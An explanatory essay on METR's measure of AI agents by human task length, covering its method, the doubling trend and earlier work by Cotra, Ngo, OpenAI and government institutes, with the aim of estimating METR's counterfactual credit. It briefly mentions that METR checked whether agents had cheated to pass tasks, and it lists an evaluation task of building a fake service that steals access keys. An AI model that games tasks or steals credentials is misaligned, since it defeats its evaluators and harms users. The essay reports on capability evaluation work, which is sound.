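# METR's counterfactual credit for measuring AI agents by task length

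## What METR measured and what counterfactual credit means

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous their abilities might be. It does not sell models, unlike frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable ones. On 19 March 2025 METR proposed a new measure for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. It is based on how long the tasks an agent can complete would take a skilled person, rather than how many test questions the agent gets right. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), included a chart showing that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

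The chart became famous, and the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters and frontier labs now measure AI by task length too. Estimating how much later they would have done so without METR requires specifying what METR contributed and what it means to give anyone credit for it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, addresses a practical problem with tracking AI progress through benchmarks, or standard tests. Models reach the top of each new benchmark within a few years or less, and a score on one can't be converted into a score on another. As a result, nobody could compare GPT-2, a 2019 text generator, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 agent that writes working software, on a single scale. The time a task takes a human provides such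 a scale. It is also a reasonable stand-in for difficulty because, as METR observed, agents tend to fail at stringing many actions together more than at any single step.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software work. The 66 shortest take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours. For example, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. The other seven are machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours.

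METR measured task length by timing professionals with about five years' experience on average, and collected over 800 of these human baselines. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, whereas the arithmetic mean would be two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length instead.

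METR then gave each model a scaffold, software that provides tools and keeps the model working, and ran each agent about eight times on each task. It scored every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, it set the pass mark at the level of human performance.

The final step turns passes and fails into one number per agent, by fitting this curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task and t is the task's length. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it equals one half when x is zero. That happens when t equals h, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The other unknown, β, sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success (passes divided by fails) are (h/t)^β.

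Some invented results show the curve at work. Suppose an agent makes eight runs at each of four tasks:

| Task length | Passes out of 8 | Odds of success | Odds × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 7 | 105 minutes |
| 35 minutes | 6 | 3 | 105 minutes |
| 175 minutes | 3 | 3/5 | 105 minutes |
| 315 minutes | 2 | 1/3 | 105 minutes |

The longest task is 21 times as long as the shortest, and the agent's odds of success on it are 21 times lower. Because the odds fall in exact proportion to length, β is 1, and h, the 50% horizon, is the constant in the last column, 105 minutes. None of the four tasks is that long, so this horizon comes from the curve rather than from a task on which the agent was seen to pass half its runs. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is 105/4, or about 26 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon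 could still be 105 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be less than 7 minutes.

Real results never line up like this, so a computer searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task that closely resembles many others in the collection, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the fit.

A 50% horizon of two hours means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people about two hours. The agent usually finishes much faster than people do, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone competent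 who has never seen the project, and who is therefore slower than the person who does the job every day. The figures apply to software tasks. One of the paper's main authors later wrote for METR that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer by sight.

### The trend since 2019

METR plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope gives the paper's main result, that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR calculated the interval by recomputing the trend 10,000 times on randomly redrawn sets of tasks and runs. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, an increase of between eleven and twelve doublings in six years. The 80%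 horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 days.

Kwa and colleagues trusted the doubling time more than the horizon of any one model, because an error in judging task difficulty can shift the whole trend line without changing its slope. If the hour-long tasks in the collection happen to be easy, for example, every model looks better than it should, but the doubling time stays the same. They used the doubling time to project that models would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also noticed that o3 was above the trend line, a possible sign that progress had sped up since 2024.

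### Where the measure stands in late 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that took eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new collection, the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. That is a sevenfold gain in a year, compared with a little over threefold on the original trend.

The larger collection soon became too easy for the models as well. METR's February 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and declined to take the figure literally. An agent that passes nearly every task has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it would fail half the time. In one experiment in METR's March 2026 note on the problem, changing Opus 4.6's record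 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. A few careless failures on trivial tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Excluding tasks that are publicly available online cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. The same month, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had inflated recent horizons, which lowered some of them by up to 20%.

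On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The point-by-point series ended there, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) noted in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The two Berkeley statisticians refitted METR's data and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than thirty-minute ones. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth.

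*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reached much the same conclusion after allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, which METR's method treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed people were systematically fast or slow. ErnestScribbler did not test whether stronger people had taken on the harder tasks, which could bend the trend itself.

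METR replaced the old chart on 20 November 2026, when it published new measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months. This is a tenfold increase each year. The models did worse on work that no program can grade, which the update also includes. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

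### Credit as delay

Counterfactual credit for a discovery depends on how much later it would have come without the people being credited, whereas credit usually goes to whoever was first. METR's claim to be first is weak at one important point, since Kwa and colleagues themselves say that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had already proposed human time as a yardstick for AI. But the order of publication is a poor guide to what METR changed. Someone who makes an unused idea usable can save everyone years without having thought of it first, while someone who is first by a week saves only that week.

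Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contributor. Other people could in principle have invented METR's method, so the natural unit for that difference is time. The delay is how much later forecasters or labs would have adopted a comparable measure if METR had not produced its own. It is close to zero if another group was about to publish the same thing, and it may be several years if no one was. Nobody can observe the world without METR, so the evidence can only make some delays more probable than others, and any estimate should be a range.

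A comparable substitute has to express an agent's ability in human time, apply the same tasks to models from different companies, and cover models from far enough back to show a rate of growth. A looser standard would shorten the estimated delay, because some partial substitute nearly always exists, while requiring METR's exact formula would lengthen it for no good reason.

Even a short delay matters in this field. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, so if readers had had to wait nine months for a rival chart, agents would already have been able to handle tasks about six times as long when it appeared.

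Judging credit by delay can miss real contributions. If two groups would each have produced the measure in the same month, removing either one causes no delay, so neither gets credit, even though the measure exists only because of them. One way to handle such cases is the Shapley value, which averages each contributor's added value over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

### Five contributions, unequally hard to replace

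What METR supplied was a bundle, and the parts would not all have been equally slow to turn up elsewhere.

The idea is to express an AI's ability as a length of human work. Nguyen and Fithian call anchoring ability to an outside scale the chart's key idea, and they cite a precedent outside AI, the Lexile Framework, which ties a reader's test score to the difficulty of texts. An idea is easy to copy, but it has no effect until someone acts on it.

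The formal measure is the definition of h and the method of fitting it. METR borrowed most of it from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together from right and wrong answers. METR's change was to base difficulty on how long tasks take humans instead of inferring it from the answers. A competent statistician who already had the idea and the data could have done this quickly. Choosing 50% as the headline success rate was a sensible judgement. METR has since explained that a 99% horizon would need about 300 very different tasks at every length.

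Collecting the human-time data required recruiting and paying skilled people to do the tasks, because the times could not be found in a textbook.

To extend the trend back to 2019, METR needed tasks so short that GPT-2 could complete some of them, which nobody building a test for current agents would have bothered to make. METR made 66 tasks of a few seconds each for this purpose, and without them the error bars on the long trend are very wide. METR also needed to run old models, but by the time of the paper OpenAI had already withdrawn the original GPT-3 and two versions of GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues used the nearest available stand-ins. Anyone starting later would have faced the same gap or a wider one, so this part of METR's work became harder to replace with each model that a company retired.

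The running series is METR's practice of measuring new models from every lab on the same tasks and publishing the results. By May 2026 it included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and from the Chinese developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Each evaluation took METR at least a week or two, partly because people had to check by hand whether an agent had cheated to pass. In May METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a figure. Even with these gaps, a lab could hardly have produced the series itself, since readers would tend to doubt a company that ranks its rivals' models against its own.

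These parts also depend on each other. A team would decide that human time is worth measuring before paying engineers to complete timed tasks, so some of the delays would have added up, while others could have overlapped.

### What counts as adoption

The delay ends when a frontier lab adopts the measure, either by using task length in its own tests or by writing it into the thresholds at which its safety policy calls for stronger precautions. Quoting METR's figure for a new model does not count as adoption, because it doesn't change the lab's own practice.

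Using human time to measure task length does not require agreement with METR's results either. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how well their models do at tasks of different lengths in the companies' own work, and both measured length in human time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used those data to attack the forecasts built on METR's chart. At 80% success, the horizons he extrapolated from the chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

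A forecaster has adopted the measure if a different horizon or doubling time would have changed the forecast. Showing the chart on a slide is not enough. Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 qualify. In January of that year, Cotra, who now works at METR, started from the longest horizon measured by then, about five hours, and extended the old doubling time to get a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra then raised the median guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. By early March, with Opus 4.6 measured at about 12 hours, Cotra already thought the forecast looked much too low.

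Labs and forecasters rely on different parts of METR's work. A lab that grades its models on its own staff's work can supply its own tasks and timings, so it needs little more from METR than the idea and a way to fit the curve. Cotra's forecast needed a growth rate measured over years and a new measurement for the newest model, neither of which a forecaster could have produced without testing models. Without METR, the delay could therefore have been short for labs and long for forecasters.

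## Earlier writings that ranked AI by task length

Besides Richard Ngo's proposal to judge AI by human time, Kwa and colleagues cite two reports from 2020, by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, as discussions of "similar concepts". Those reports are less similar to METR's measure than that phrase implies. Ngo's proposal is close enough that its forecast can be checked against METR's chart.

### Effective horizon length, 2020

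Cotra wanted to estimate when anyone could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used one formula for the computation that such training would need:

training computation = F × H × K·P^α

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs in one subjective second, the amount of experience a person takes in during a second. Cotra estimated that GPT-3's training text came to about 3,000 subjective years of reading. K·P^α, where K and α are constants, is the number of samples the model needs to learn from, and larger models need more.

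H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a model must process on average before the training procedure can tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. H is short when a model learns to predict the next word of a text, because the answer is available immediately, and long when it learns to run a company, because the results of a decision may take years to appear.

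Cotra considered a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. That takes people hours, so Cotra set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. A model with three billion parameters, running at 10^11 operations per subjective second, would need roughly 6.5 × 10^10 samples. Multiplying H by the operations per second and the number of samples gives about 2 × 10^25 operations, which Cotra priced at $200 million in 2020. With a horizon of one second, the same formula gives a cost of about $55,000.

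Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty in this part of the forecast and thought values from one second to several years were plausible. Cotra also suspected that differing intuitions about H caused much of the disagreement over when transformative AI would arrive, a question that the research institute Epoch AI later studied.

This scheme uses human time only as a unit for counting data. By Cotra's figures, a game of Dota takes people about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota-playing system learned to play strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, because its quick fighting skills made up for mediocre long-range strategy. A customer-service call lasts a few minutes, but much of what a model must learn to handle one is how to produce sensible English, and the horizon for that is closer to a single word. Two tasks that take a person equally long can therefore have very different effective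 horizons.

The passage closest to METR's measure is a footnote where Cotra observed that the tasks GPT-3 did well would mostly take a person less than a minute, and took this as a sign that its effective horizon was short. The footnote covers only one model, and Cotra did not build a scale from it. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, calls Cotra's report the first discussion of horizons it knows of, but says its own definition derives more directly from Ngo's work.

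In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020), a colleague of Cotra's, estimated how many operations per second would suffice to do what the brain does, and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. Carlsmith left the question of how much computation training would take to Cotra, who drew on the analysis but chose a central value for F ten times higher. Kwa and colleagues fairly describe the two as developers of a single framework, but Carlsmith's work has even less to do with task length than Cotra's, and its estimates give no way to rank AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do.

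### Ngo's t-AGI, 2023

Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed to stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a line that a system either has or has not crossed. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, defined a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get only time t for each one. The post gives examples for six values of t:

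| Time t | Tasks at which a t-AGI would have to beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognizing objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Writing insightful essays, negotiating business deals, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
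| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing a new operating system, making novel scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thought people can almost always divide a longer project, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into parts that can be done without understanding the whole.

Ngo expected long tasks to be harder for AI for several reasons. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for people, although evolution selected them for it. The longer a language model runs, the further it strays from anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computation, a point for which Ngo cited Cotra's report. It takes more calendar time too, so developers can gather fewer examples.

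In the spring of 2023, Ngo judged existing systems to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. These were impressions, and Ngo wrote that the framework's value was ultimately an empirical question. Ngo had come up with the framework two years earlier but had never shared it widely, and warned readers to allow for this because it would have stayed private if it had fared badly in that time.

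Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that what a person does during a task matters more than how long it takes. Byrnes had once spent a month or two puzzling over the design of a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and had developed concepts that existed nowhere on the internet. Byrnes thought language models would never be able to do a month of original lidar research, but expected AI to soon be able to summarize a 10,000-page book, which is also a one-month task. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, and predicted only that it would become able to do them closer together in time than one would otherwise expect.

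METR's data later provided evidence on this dispute. Across the tasks that Kwa and colleagues assembled, human time alone accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. They also found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models, as Byrnes would have expected. None of their tasks took humans close to a month, so the data did not settle the lidar case.

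### The forecasts of 2023

Under the same post, Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of AI 2027, asked how long it would be before an AI could string tasks together coherently over several days. Ngo estimated six to seven years, in an answer he called "very haphazard". He took a day to be about 10,000 seconds and put systems at the time at one second. If t rose tenfold every 1.5 years, the four tenfold steps would take six years.

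Kokotajlo replied that the growth rate itself would rise, and made a table of t in seconds. Both columns are Kokotajlo's, including the first, which extends Ngo's rate and which Kokotajlo headed with Ngo's name and a question mark.

| Year | Ngo's rate (seconds) | Kokotajlo's guess (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | Infinity |

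Kokotajlo extended the column for Ngo's rate to 2032. It reaches 10,000 seconds, which Ngo used as a round number for a day, in 2029, and a million seconds in 2032.

Kokotajlo gave two reasons for the steepening curve. First, an AI that is very good at all 2,000-second tasks should need only a little more training to handle much longer ones. Second, by that point it would also be doing a large part of AI research, so each further step would take less time than the last.

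Kokotajlo connected the first reason to Cotra's effective horizon. As Kokotajlo understood it, Cotra and others thought AI would need a great deal of training on long tasks to complete them, and so estimated that transformative AI would take something like 10^36 operations. Kokotajlo expected training on short tasks, with a little adjustment on long ones, to be enough, and guessed 10^29, ten million times less. On that view, a model trained with a short effective horizon could still complete long tasks, so one cannot infer a system's task length from Cotra's H.

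### The forecasts beside METR's chart

A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so Ngo's rate of tenfold every 1.5 years means a doubling every 165 days, or 5.4 months. METR's estimate was 207 days, or 6.8 months, and Ngo's guess was one day below its 95% interval. Ngo also said that more careful case studies might justify doubling or halving the 1.5 years. That would give doubling times of 2.7 to 10.8 months, a range that contains METR's whole interval.

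Ngo's starting point of one second was much further off. At Ngo's rate, it would have grown to about 17 seconds in the roughly 22 months from the post to early 2025. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the end of that period, as about 55 minutes. That is nearly 200 times as long.

Almost all of the gap between Ngo's figures and METR's already existed when Ngo wrote. GPT-4 was the leading model then, and Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's method gives it a horizon of 4 minutes, 240 times Ngo's one second. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's horizon grew about 14-fold, while Ngo's rate gives 17-fold growth. The comparison is a little rough because the two METR figures come from different versions of its task collection.

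A more generous reading of the post also brings its task lengths close to METR's. Starting from Ngo's remark that systems were close to one minute, the same rate gives 17 minutes by early 2025. On METR's chart of 80% horizons, the AI Futures Project read off one minute for GPT-4 and fifteen for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This match depends on choosing the most favourable starting point and success rate after the fact. The post also contains a faster forecast, from one minute to one hour in "a couple of years". That means a doubling about every four months, so Ngo's 2023 statements support more than one trend.

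The forecast date depends heavily on the starting level. Ngo's rate reaches a working month of 167 hours in early 2032 if it starts from one second in 2023, but in mid-2028 if it starts from METR's 55 minutes in early 2025. A forecaster in 2025 who had only Ngo's post could have guessed the slope almost correctly and still been off by more than three years.

Kokotajlo was right that growth would speed up, since METR's successive estimates of the yearly gain have risen from a little over threefold to tenfold. Kokotajlo's column rises even faster, with a twentyfold jump between 2025 and 2026. A later commenter in the thread, citing horizon data, wrote that the prediction was holding up well and that the trend might be faster than exponential.

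### Why the two definitions give different lengths

METR's horizon and Ngo's t are both lengths of human time, but a system can have a long horizon and a small t. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour programming tasks and can hardly do anything else that takes people more than ten seconds. Its horizon is an hour because METR uses software tasks, but its t is about ten seconds because Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo said that the numbers in the table referred to systems that can do "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks" of a given length. METR's finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on work that requires seeing a screen suggests that a difference in scope could explain much of a 200-fold gap. Kwa and colleagues likewise say that they are forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, not Ngo's "1-month AGI".

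Ngo's t also differs from METR's task length because it limits how long the human competitors can work. To test whether a system is a 1-hour AGI, an examiner would have to draw tasks from every kind of mental work, give experts an hour for each, and have judges compare the results with the system's. The system qualifies if it beats most of the experts on most of the tasks. The examiner would then have to repeat this with other time limits to find the largest t at which the system still wins. In METR's method, length is a property of the task, and the agent only has to complete the task.

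METR did something like Ngo's test for its seven machine learning research problems. It gave people eight hours to score as highly as they could, and set the agents' pass mark at the average score of those who had worked seven to nine hours.

Kwa and colleagues applied their method to their own human participants on the rest of the collection. METR paid these people for up to eight hours per task, yet their horizon was only about an hour and a half, shorter than the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low, because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to tasks where they expected to earn more. A test built on Ngo's definition would have had the same problem, since it depends on how hard the human competitors try.

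In 2023, one reader asked how the definition would classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. Another pointed out that "most" has no fixed meaning without a procedure for sampling cognitive tasks. METR avoided both problems by limiting its measure to a fixed collection of software tasks.

### Altman's question, 2024

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, Fridman asked OpenAI's chief executive how much of YouTube would be AI-generated within five years. Altman replied that people usually ask what percentage of jobs AI will take over, and that a better question is how many of the economy's five-second, five-minute, five-hour and perhaps five-day tasks it can do. He said AI would work "over longer and longer time horizons for more and more tasks".

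Altman's question, like METR's curve, was about the share of tasks done at each length, but he gave no shares. Later in the interview, he said that GPT-4 could sometimes break a longer task into steps and carry some of them out, which was "very magical" but did not happen often. The phrase "time horizon" was also ambiguous, since it could mean how long a machine keeps running. METR (2026) has since had to explain that its measure is not how long an AI can work independently.

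The remark is good evidence that OpenAI would have had the idea without METR. But it contains no result, method or plan, so it does little to show that OpenAI would have published a measurement.

### Two years without a measurement

In METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolate their trend to one working month partly because Ngo had described what a 1-month AGI could do. If the access date in their reference list is right, METR's staff were reading Ngo's post on t-AGI by 21 March 2024, a year before they published, though such dates are often recorded carelessly. The new step was turning a comparison with experts into a success rate that can be plotted against a release date. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a follow-up analysis of METR's results, applies the word "novel" to exactly this step, the use of time horizons "at a chosen success rate".

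Nearly two years passed between Ngo's post and METR's paper, and anyone could have measured the trend in that time. Ngo had listed predictions for the end of 2025, including one that AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. A reader, Jacob Pfau, set up prediction markets on them, and another reader made a video of the post. Kokotajlo wrote that both he and Ngo would be "very interested in trying to track/measure growth in t-AGI", Ngo to extrapolate the rate and Kokotajlo to see how long was left before the growth became runaway. That is the closest any of these texts comes to stating an intention to measure, but neither of them published a measured trend before METR did. A commenter later suggested revisiting the predictions, prompted by another METR report, on AI research and development tasks.

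The absence of published plans for a similar measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. Groups seldom announce experiments they are planning, and companies are the least likely to, so published writings would look much the same whether or not someone was preparing a rival measurement. There was also no reason to pay engineers for eight-hour tasks when models like GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. Agents became worth testing on work that takes minutes or hours only around the time of GPT-4, so the years from 2020 to 2023 are a poor guide to how long the idea would have gone unused without METR.

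Ngo's warning about selection applies to anyone who searches for METR's forerunners. People were describing AI progress in many ways, and the searcher picks out remarks about task length only because METR's chart succeeded. A reader in 2023 would have had no special reason to expect this framing to become the standard one.

Without METR, none of the delay would have come from waiting for the idea, which was already in these earlier writings. The writings give almost no indication of how long the measurement would have taken, because a guess about growth needs no data, while METR's chart needed hundreds of timed attempts. The people best placed to produce a substitute were those who had already begun timing humans on the tasks they set for AI.

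## Lab and government tests that already recorded human time

By February 2025, two frontier labs and two government institutes had published tests or policies that described AI tasks by how long they would take a person. Each included some of the elements that METR combined a month later, though several of these had originally come from METR.

### The UK institute's short and long tasks

On 20 May 2024, ten months before METR's paper, the UK government's AI Safety Institute published results for five publicly available language models. AISI (2024) ran some of them as agents on software tasks and rated each task's difficulty by the estimated time an expert software engineer would need. Short-horizon tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, would take under an hour. Long-horizon tasks, such as building a web app, could take more than four hours and up to 20.

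Two models completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. A third completed less than 10% of the short tasks, and the institute did not try it on the long ones. On long tasks, the models tended to plan well at first but then fail to test their work or correct an early mistake. METR later attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, so the institute had already observed what was limiting agents.

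A reader quoted these results under Ngo's post on t-AGI as evidence for the framework, but they were not enough to give a time horizon. Suppose every short task takes 20 minutes. A 20% success rate means odds of 1/4, which puts the 50% horizon at 5 minutes if the slope β of METR's curve is 1, and at 10 minutes if β is 2. Results at a second task length would normally show which slope is right, but both slopes predict almost no passes on tasks of four hours or more, and the institute ran each version of a long task only five times.

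The institute also borrowed its long tasks from METR, apart from one that it wrote itself, and its short tasks from METR and from GAIA, a public set of questions for AI assistants.

### The tests of o1

The UK institute again used human time in December 2024, when it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 shortly before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported the British results by task family, a group of variants of one task, and listed the time an expert would need for each family. The dividing line between short and long tasks was now one hour. The table gives some of the results for o1 and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

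| Task family | Expert time | o1, share of runs passed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, share of runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what rule a hidden function applies | 5 minutes | 84% | 51% |
| Answer questions with tools that may be faulty | 10 minutes | 24% | 72% |
| Repair faults on Linux servers (harder set) | 20–45 minutes | 35% | 34% |
| Debug small software libraries | 30 minutes | 90% | 100% |
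| Build a fake Anthropic service that steals access keys | 1 hour | 30% | 60% |
| Debug the training of a machine learning model | 1–2 hours | 5% | 5% |
| Remove duplicates from a dataset efficiently | 6 hours | 0% | 0% |

These results include the data METR's calculation uses, a human time for each task family and a pass or fail for each run. The institute ran most tasks ten times and converted graded scores to passes or fails with a fixed cutoff. Success falls unevenly as tasks get longer. For example, o1 did far better on 30-minute debugging than on 10-minute questions with faulty tools. Only three families took people an hour or more, so any curve fitted to these results would have depended heavily on which three they were.

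The institute did not fit one. It reported averages for short and long tasks, with o1 passing 55% of runs on the short families and 12% on the long ones. It agreed that larger human baselines would give better time estimates but did not think this mattered much, because its conclusions about a model would not change if a task took an expert 6 or 10 hours instead of 8. That is reasonable for judging whether a model is dangerous now, but the difference matters for measuring growth, because going from 6 to 10 hours is about three-quarters of a doubling, or five months of progress on METR's original trend.

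METR also supplied just over half of this test's task families, and the time estimates came largely from its baselines. If METR had done everything except write its March 2025 paper, the UK institute would still have had METR's tasks and timings and could have fitted a curve to them. If METR had never existed, the institute would first have had to write many more tasks and time its own experts.

The American institute had a source of human times that was independent of METR. It tested o1 and four other models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that Stanford University researchers had collected from professional competitions. Each challenge comes with a first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. None of the five models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes, even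 with ten attempts at each.

The American institute published this pattern as a table and noted that models were more likely to solve challenges with short first solve times. It called competitors' performance a noisy proxy for difficulty, which is fair, because a first solve time measures the fastest team in a contest rather than a typical professional, and team sizes differed between competitions. These times would still have shown a rising trend if models improved, but a 30-minute horizon on this scale would not mean 30 minutes of ordinary work.

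### OpenAI's four time bands

OpenAI recorded human time on a larger scale than either institute. It used tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of the reports were too vague to act on, and some of the tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers looking at each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (13 August 2024) presented the cleaned set of 500 tasks.

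OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* also asked the developers to rate difficulty by estimating how long an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the project would take to understand the problem, find a solution and write the code. They chose one of four time bands.

| Time band | OpenAI's example | Tasks in the set of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some assertions to a function | 196 |
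| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs a bit of thought | 259 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function or editing several files | 45, together with the next band |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure problem that needs a lot of research and over 100 changed lines | |

OpenAI's headline result was that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks, about twice its score on the original benchmark. To check the screening, OpenAI also charted the success rate in each time band, averaged over several scaffolds. The rate within each band rose, which suggested that the screening had removed impossible tasks. If OpenAI had only replaced hard tasks with easy ones, those rates would have stayed the same.

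So OpenAI had success rates by task length seven months before METR's paper, and METR itself later reused these annotations. But the bands are a rougher measure of time than METR's baselines, because they are based on guesses instead of timed attempts. The guesses are probably too low, since the developers had already studied the correct solution when they estimated the difficulty, and a problem looks quicker once the answer is known. OpenAI also told them to leave out the time spent learning the project, whereas METR timed people who had never seen it. The same bug could therefore count as 30 minutes for OpenAI and two hours for METR.

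The time bands were also poorly suited to fitting a time horizon. Only 9% of the tasks took over an hour, even though OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, and the shortest band grouped 20-second tasks with 14-minute ones.

### OpenAI's chart of February 2025

OpenAI came even closer to METR's approach on 2 February 2025, six weeks before METR published, when it launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) charted the agent's success on expert-level tasks by the number of hours a person would need for them, and separately by the tasks' estimated economic value.

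The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes* reported that the agent succeeded on over 20% of tasks that take people one to three hours and on about 13–14% of those that take four hours or more, with little further decline as tasks grew longer. Its success rate fell from almost 20% on low-value tasks to around 9% on high-value ones. OpenAI concluded that economic value predicted success better than hours did, because "the things that models find difficult are different to what humans find time-consuming."

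This seems to contradict the finding by Kwa and colleagues that human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' success, but both results can be right. METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a range of about a hundred thousand to one, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty will separate tasks that far apart. OpenAI's charts began at about an hour, so the tasks differed much less in length, and other differences between them could easily hide the effect of time. OpenAI was also testing web research, while METR was testing software. An analyst at OpenAI who looked only at these charts would still have had good reason to drop hours as a measure.

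### Hours in Anthropic's safety policy

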